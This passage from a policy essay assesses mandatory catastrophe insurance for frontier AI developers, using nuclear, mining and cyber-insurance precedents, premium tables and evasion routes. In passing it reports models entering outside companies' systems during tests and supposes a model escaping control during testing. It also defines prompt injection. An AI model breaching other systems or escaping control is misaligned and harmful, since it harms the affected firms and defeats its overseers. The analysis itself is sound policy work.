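Anthropic's finances have changed a great deal since then. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which drew on the company's securities filing of 2 November. A $20 billion judgment would now equal less than four months' revenue. But that revenue is not spare, because Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter and has about $895 billion of future spending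 commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge.

*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites press figures that put OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion. Investors have therefore already accepted a one-year loss about as large as Trout's judgment, but they might be less willing to pay for damages than for growth.

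Large developers can clearly pay for ordinary harms. Anthropic settled copyright claims for $1.5 billion and kept growing, although its insurance did not cover the whole sum (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). A $200 billion catastrophe could ruin most developers, except perhaps the big technology companies.

It is not clear that careless developers are poorer than careful ones. Anthropic, Meta and Google, three of the richest developers, all acknowledged in 2026 that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and reports by CNN and The Indian Express. But poorer developers may simply run or report fewer such tests.

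Trout expects developers to neglect catastrophic risks mainly because they are racing for market share. Competition encourages them to fix a chatbot's false answers because doing so wins customers, but research on a disaster that may never happen wins few, and rivals can copy the results. Trout also suspects that the developer willing to build the most powerful system fastest is the one that most underestimates the danger. The evidence is suggestive. OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to work on controlling superhuman systems, journalists have reported developers rushing their safety tests, and 70 percent of machine learning researchers in one survey wanted safety research to have higher priority.

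Anthropic describes the same pressures. It told investors that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). It also said that more safety testing could hurt its competitive position, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reported. Companies list every conceivable danger in such filings, so this is weak evidence of how Anthropic behaves. But another $20 billion in the bank would not make it worry less about a competitor's head start. Trout similarly guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion.

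A capital floor could even make a struggling start-up less careful. Suppose a developer has $3 billion and spends $200 million a month more than it earns. It has 15 months to find new money. If the law makes it stop work when its capital falls below $2 billion, it has only five months, and a three-month delay for safety testing becomes much harder to accept. Trout cites a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which firms that are mainly afraid of running out of money take less care than their assets alone would predict. Evans and Gilpatric nonetheless prefer capital floors to insurance for such firms. Trout disagrees, for roughly the reason shown in this example.

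The condition fails for the richest developers. Small developers could not pay for a catastrophe, but the condition is untested for them because no study compares their precautions with those of larger firms doing similar work.

### Could an underwriter see care without a record of losses?

Nuclear insurers found ways to judge operators despite having very few accidents to learn from. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers harm to the public from US reactors, employs nuclear engineers and inspects the plants it insures. Each plant gets an engineering rating, and a poor rating adds a surcharge to the premium. The ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports on the same plants and with the industry's private safety index.

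The pool also seems to have judged the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' rate would mean an accident every four years, and the report's rate one every 200 years. A 1992 review of the accident record found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

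But inspections did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, even though the pool was already insuring operators. Afterwards, operators realised that one bad plant could turn the public against all of them, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to monitor plants more closely. The institute inspects plants and sends operators report cards. The operators' mutual insurer covers only the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. When one plant owner resisted, the institute leaked damaging information to the federal regulator, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Peer pressure worked partly because the regulator could revoke a licence.

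In these examples insurers and fellow operators changed how plants were run and who ran them. Trout gives no case of an operator leaving the industry because it could not get insurance, so the nuclear record is much better evidence that insurance changes operators' conduct than that it keeps careless operators out.

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few operators and potentially very large policies. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more scrutiny than smaller ones. An insurer can also refuse cover to developers that lack a particular safeguard, instead of pricing every precaution. Cyber insurers do this with customers whose staff can log in with only a password. Trout suggests requiring protection against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack a model. A mutual could also borrow engineers from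 its members, as the nuclear industry does.

An inspector would have a harder time knowing what to look for at an AI developer than at a nuclear reactor. Engineers broadly agree on what a well-run reactor looks like, and a reactor keeps the same basic design for decades. There is no agreed list of precautions that would stop a highly capable model from escaping control, and a developer may replace its best model within months of an inspection. Most of the people best placed to write such a list work for the developers. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) add in *Catastrophic Liability* that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, where outsiders can't see them. They also describe how Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while overlooking serious problems, so a checklist can give false assurance even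 in a mature industry.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to rely on facts that are easy to check, such as the size of a developer's business and the industries that use its products. Trout largely accepts this, but replies that crude premiums would still make developers bear some of the expected cost of a catastrophe and so discourage them from deploying models too fast. That may be a good reason to charge developers for risk, but crude premiums would not screen out careless developers, because a careless developer would pay the same as a careful one with the same sales, just as miners in Western Australia pay the same for the same area of disturbed land.

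Cyber insurance shows that an insurer can do well without distinguishing safer customers from riskier ones. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet US cyber insurers as a group paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums that year. Trout takes this as evidence that they price the total risk well, but warns that it doesn't show much about whether they charge each customer the right amount.

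Insurers can also reduce their losses without making anyone safer. Some cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging findings out of court. Trout would discourage this with strict liability, which makes evidence of carelessness less worth hiding.

The condition that insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones is easier to meet for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. Claims for ordinary harms arrive often enough for an insurer to learn within a few years which developers generate them, and anyone can test how often a chatbot invents facts. For catastrophes, an insurer could probably spot a developer that does no serious testing, but ranking the rest by risk would be mostly guesswork.

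### Can anybody estimate the harm?

Suppose a developer's safety team asks for three more months to test a finished model. The delay would cost $2 billion and cut the chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. It pays for itself only if a disaster would cost more than $200 billion, because 1 percent of $200 billion is $2 billion.

The developer's stake is whatever it would lose itself, directly or through its premium. The table shows how much the delay would save the developer on different amounts of insurance if the insurer could see the drop in risk. The last column assumes the insurer charges five to seven times the expected loss, the multiple AI Frontiers assumed for catastrophe bonds.

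| Sum insured | Yearly saving if the premium equals the expected loss | Yearly saving at five to seven times the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | $100–140 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $1–1.4 billion |
| $40 billion | $400 million | $2–2.8 billion |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | $10–14 billion |

Trout proposes minimum cover of about $2 billion or more. At $2 billion, the developer saves at most $140 million a year by waiting, a small fraction of what the delay costs. Even at $20 billion, the most cover Trout thinks anyone can buy, a year's savings would be less than the cost of the delay.

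The owners of an AI developer may already stand to lose more than any insurer would cover. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025. If a disaster would wipe out that value, cutting the chance of a disaster by one percentage point is worth $3 billion to the owners, and they should accept the delay even without a requirement. Requiring $2 billion of insurance would hardly change their decision.

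Developers may still refuse to delay because they are racing rivals. Suppose $1.5 billion of the $2 billion cost is business that goes to a rival during the delay. Those customers still get a similar product, so the cost to society is only about $500 million. Society is better off with the delay if the disaster would do more than $50 billion of harm, but the developer, counting the full $2 billion, would delay only if the harm exceeded $200 billion. A rule that made every developer test for the same three months would remove most of this gap, because no rival could use the time to get ahead.

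At least one developer has delayed training a model without an insurance rule forcing it to. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. A company worried about a race among developers would want its rivals to face the same checks.

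This assumes that somebody knows the testing cuts the risk by a full percentage point. If the true reduction were a fiftieth of that, the delay would be worth its cost only with at least $10 trillion at stake. An error of that size is realistic, since the estimates from the nuclear insurers and the government report differed by a factor of fifty.

Insurers do much worse with dangers they have not thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Insurers are at least already aware that AI could cause catastrophes. Trout would also require them to search systematically for new threats, since even a poor estimate is better than leaving a danger out of the premium.

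Estimates of losses from large cyberattacks show roughly how much spread to expect. One estimate is $23.8 billion in insured US losses, and another is $1.1 trillion in total US economic losses over five years. Trout thinks the estimates might agree to within a factor of ten if they all measured the same thing. That is respectable for a rare event, but a regulator could still have to choose between $20 billion and $200 billion of cover, and only one of those requirements would justify the delay.

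The cost of ordinary harms is much easier to estimate, because there are real figures from settlements and court awards. A regulator could set a sensible minimum for copyright claims or faulty software and adjust it as more claims came in.

### Could developers avoid the rule?

Moving abroad would not help a developer much if the rule applied to sales. Kierans and colleagues explain that, under the EU's AI Act, one sign that a general-purpose model has a large market impact is that at least 10,000 registered businesses in the Union can use it, wherever its developer is based. A licensing requirement could likewise cover developers based elsewhere. At a premium of 10 percent of the sum insured, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, and a developer with billions of dollars of US sales would pay that to keep its customers. A developer with few US customers might leave.

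Subsidiaries are a more serious risk, because a developer could train its models in a company with few assets and collect the revenue in another, much as coal companies moved their clean-up obligations into weaker firms. The regulator could prevent this by making the parent company sign the policy or guarantee the subsidiary's debts. It would also need Trout's ban on captive insurers.

Developers could also use the definition of a regulated model to avoid the rules. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, so a developer could stop just short of that figure. A threshold based on what the model can do would be harder to avoid, but someone would have to test for those abilities. A rule that applied only when a developer sold a model would not cover systems it uses in-house. Nor would it cover Trout's example of a model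 that escapes during testing, so the obligation has to begin with training.

Released weights are the hardest case. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run or alter the model without the developer's help. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, The Next Web reported. A developer that sells access through its own servers can shut off a dangerous user or withdraw a faulty model, but a developer that has published the weights can do neither. When an oil company sells a well, the state knows who the buyer is and can demand a new bond, but a regulator could not demand financial security from each of the thousands of people who may copy a model.

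The developer could post security at release, but it would have to last as long as people used the copies. Many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, so a policy that lapsed in 2028 would pay nothing for harm in 2030. Other policies cover whatever happens during their term, however late the claim, so insurers can face claims long after the term ends. Asbestos exposures in the 1950s and 1960s led to enormous claims decades later, often when the insured firm no longer existed.

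A legislature would also have to decide whether developers are responsible for what other people do with their weights. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators stay liable for harm done by third parties if poor security made it possible, and they suggest the same rule for AI companies. Applied to published weights, that rule would probably make open release too expensive for all but the richest developers, however careful the others were. It would do little about foreign developers that have no assets or customers in the country, even though people there can download their files. The condition could therefore hold for developers that sell access to their models, if the rule is drafted well, but it would mostly fail for those that give their models away.

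### Would the money survive the disaster?

Ordinary claims do not threaten a sound insurer. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year of foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence, which allows for about one failure per insurer every 200 years. US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion. A $1.5 billion claim would hurt a single company that had kept the whole risk, but insurers normally spread large risks among themselves.

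After a catastrophe, the developer's own balance sheet would be poor security for victims' claims, because its share price would collapse and others would be claiming alongside them. According to Sellers, Anthropic has promised some indemnities with no upper limit, so a flaw that harmed the public and many customers could trigger many of these indemnities at once. Suppliers of computing power would also want compensation.

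Suppose a developer has $100 billion of assets, owes its victims $200 billion and owes suppliers and customers $300 billion. If all the claims rank equally, the victims collect $40 billion instead of the $100 billion they would collect if there were no other creditors. The suppliers' claims may be much smaller than the announced commitments. SpaceX's agreement to provide computing capacity at $1.25 billion a month, for instance, can be cancelled, as capefearadvisors notes. A law could also rank victims' claims first, as Texas law does for well-plugging costs.

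An outside insurer helps only if it has enough capital to pay the claims. One with $2 billion of capital that sells $20 billion of cover is as judgment-proof as the solvent depot. It has little reason to charge for the risk of a disaster that would bankrupt it, or to insist on precautions against one. Trout would accept only insurers with high credit ratings, which should rule out the weakest, but the same disaster might also bring claims on the insurer's cyber and business interruption policies.

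The mutual that Trout prefers has a related problem. Its owners would be the developers, who know the technology best and have the most reason to watch one another. But a shared flaw, or a public backlash after one company's accident, would hit them all at once, as one accident did in the nuclear industry. The mutual would need reinsurance from outside the AI industry, and the reinsurers would be less able to judge the developers. Trout's fallback, the compulsory pool of general insurers, would probably survive a slump in AI better but do less to prevent accidents.

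Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reported that Anthropic thinks no single insurer may be able to cover such a loss. Governments usually step in after disasters that large, and Trout warns that developers who expect a rescue will take less care. The state may find it especially hard to let a developer fail if it considers the company vital to the economy or national security. Wyoming faced a smaller version of this problem when it let Alpha keep mining without valid financial security.

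Some harms, such as human extinction, could not be compensated because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Even the government insurance that Trout proposed in 2024 could only tax the risk of extinction.

### Whom a flat requirement would keep out

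Insurers told Trout that they might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for about 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured. They would probably refuse to cover more than $500 million. If a mutual or a compulsory pool sold every developer $2 billion of cover at the same rates, each would pay $120 million to $200 million a year. The table compares that with revenue, though the revenue figures for Cohere, Mistral and Imbue date from mid-2025 and are probably too low now.

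| Developer | Yearly revenue | Premium as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (third quarter of 2026, times four) | $68 billion | 0.2–0.3% |
| OpenAI (2025) | $13 billion | 0.9–1.5% |
| Cohere | $100 million | 120–200% |
| Mistral | $30 million | 400–670% |
| Imbue | Under $10 million | Over 1,200% |

University groups and non-profit developers might have no revenue to meet a financial requirement. A flat requirement on every developer would therefore remove the small ones almost regardless of how they behaved, as the bond for freight brokers seems to have done to people who arranged shipments on the side.

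Opponents can fairly say that such a rule would entrench the leading companies. Incumbents could pay the premium out of a few days' sales, while a newcomer would have to raise the money before earning anything. With fewer challengers, incumbents could charge more and would face less pressure to improve their products. A mutual could make this worse, because a newcomer would have to buy the policy it needs for a licence from an insurer owned by its rivals, and show that insurer how its models work. Large developers that call for mandatory checks might be sincere about safety and still benefit from the reduced competition.

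Trout would cover only the few developers at the frontier, and would scale the sum to activity if smaller ones had to join. Any company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford the premium. OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, so $200 million would have added at most 4 percent to that budget. The cost of computing keeps out far more newcomers than the premium would. Because rivals would own the mutual, it needs a separate safeguard, such as a duty to admit any developer that meets published standards, with a government pool for those it turns away.

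Some people would welcome fewer developers. Trout cites the unilateralist's curse, the idea that when several well-meaning groups can each take a dangerous step alone, the chance that one of them misjudges it rises with their number. If each developer has a 5 percent chance of wrongly releasing a disastrous model, the chance that at least one does so is 23 percent with five developers and 40 percent with ten. But a regulator could limit the number of developers with a fixed quota of licences, and the curse is no reason to think that the richest developers are the least likely to make the mistake.

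A narrow insurance mandate avoids the entrenchment objection by sparing careful small developers, but the companies it covers can afford the premium whether or not they are careful. It could remove a careless company only if the insurer refused to cover it. A government that had just forced insurers to offer cover, to keep AI development going, might not let them refuse.
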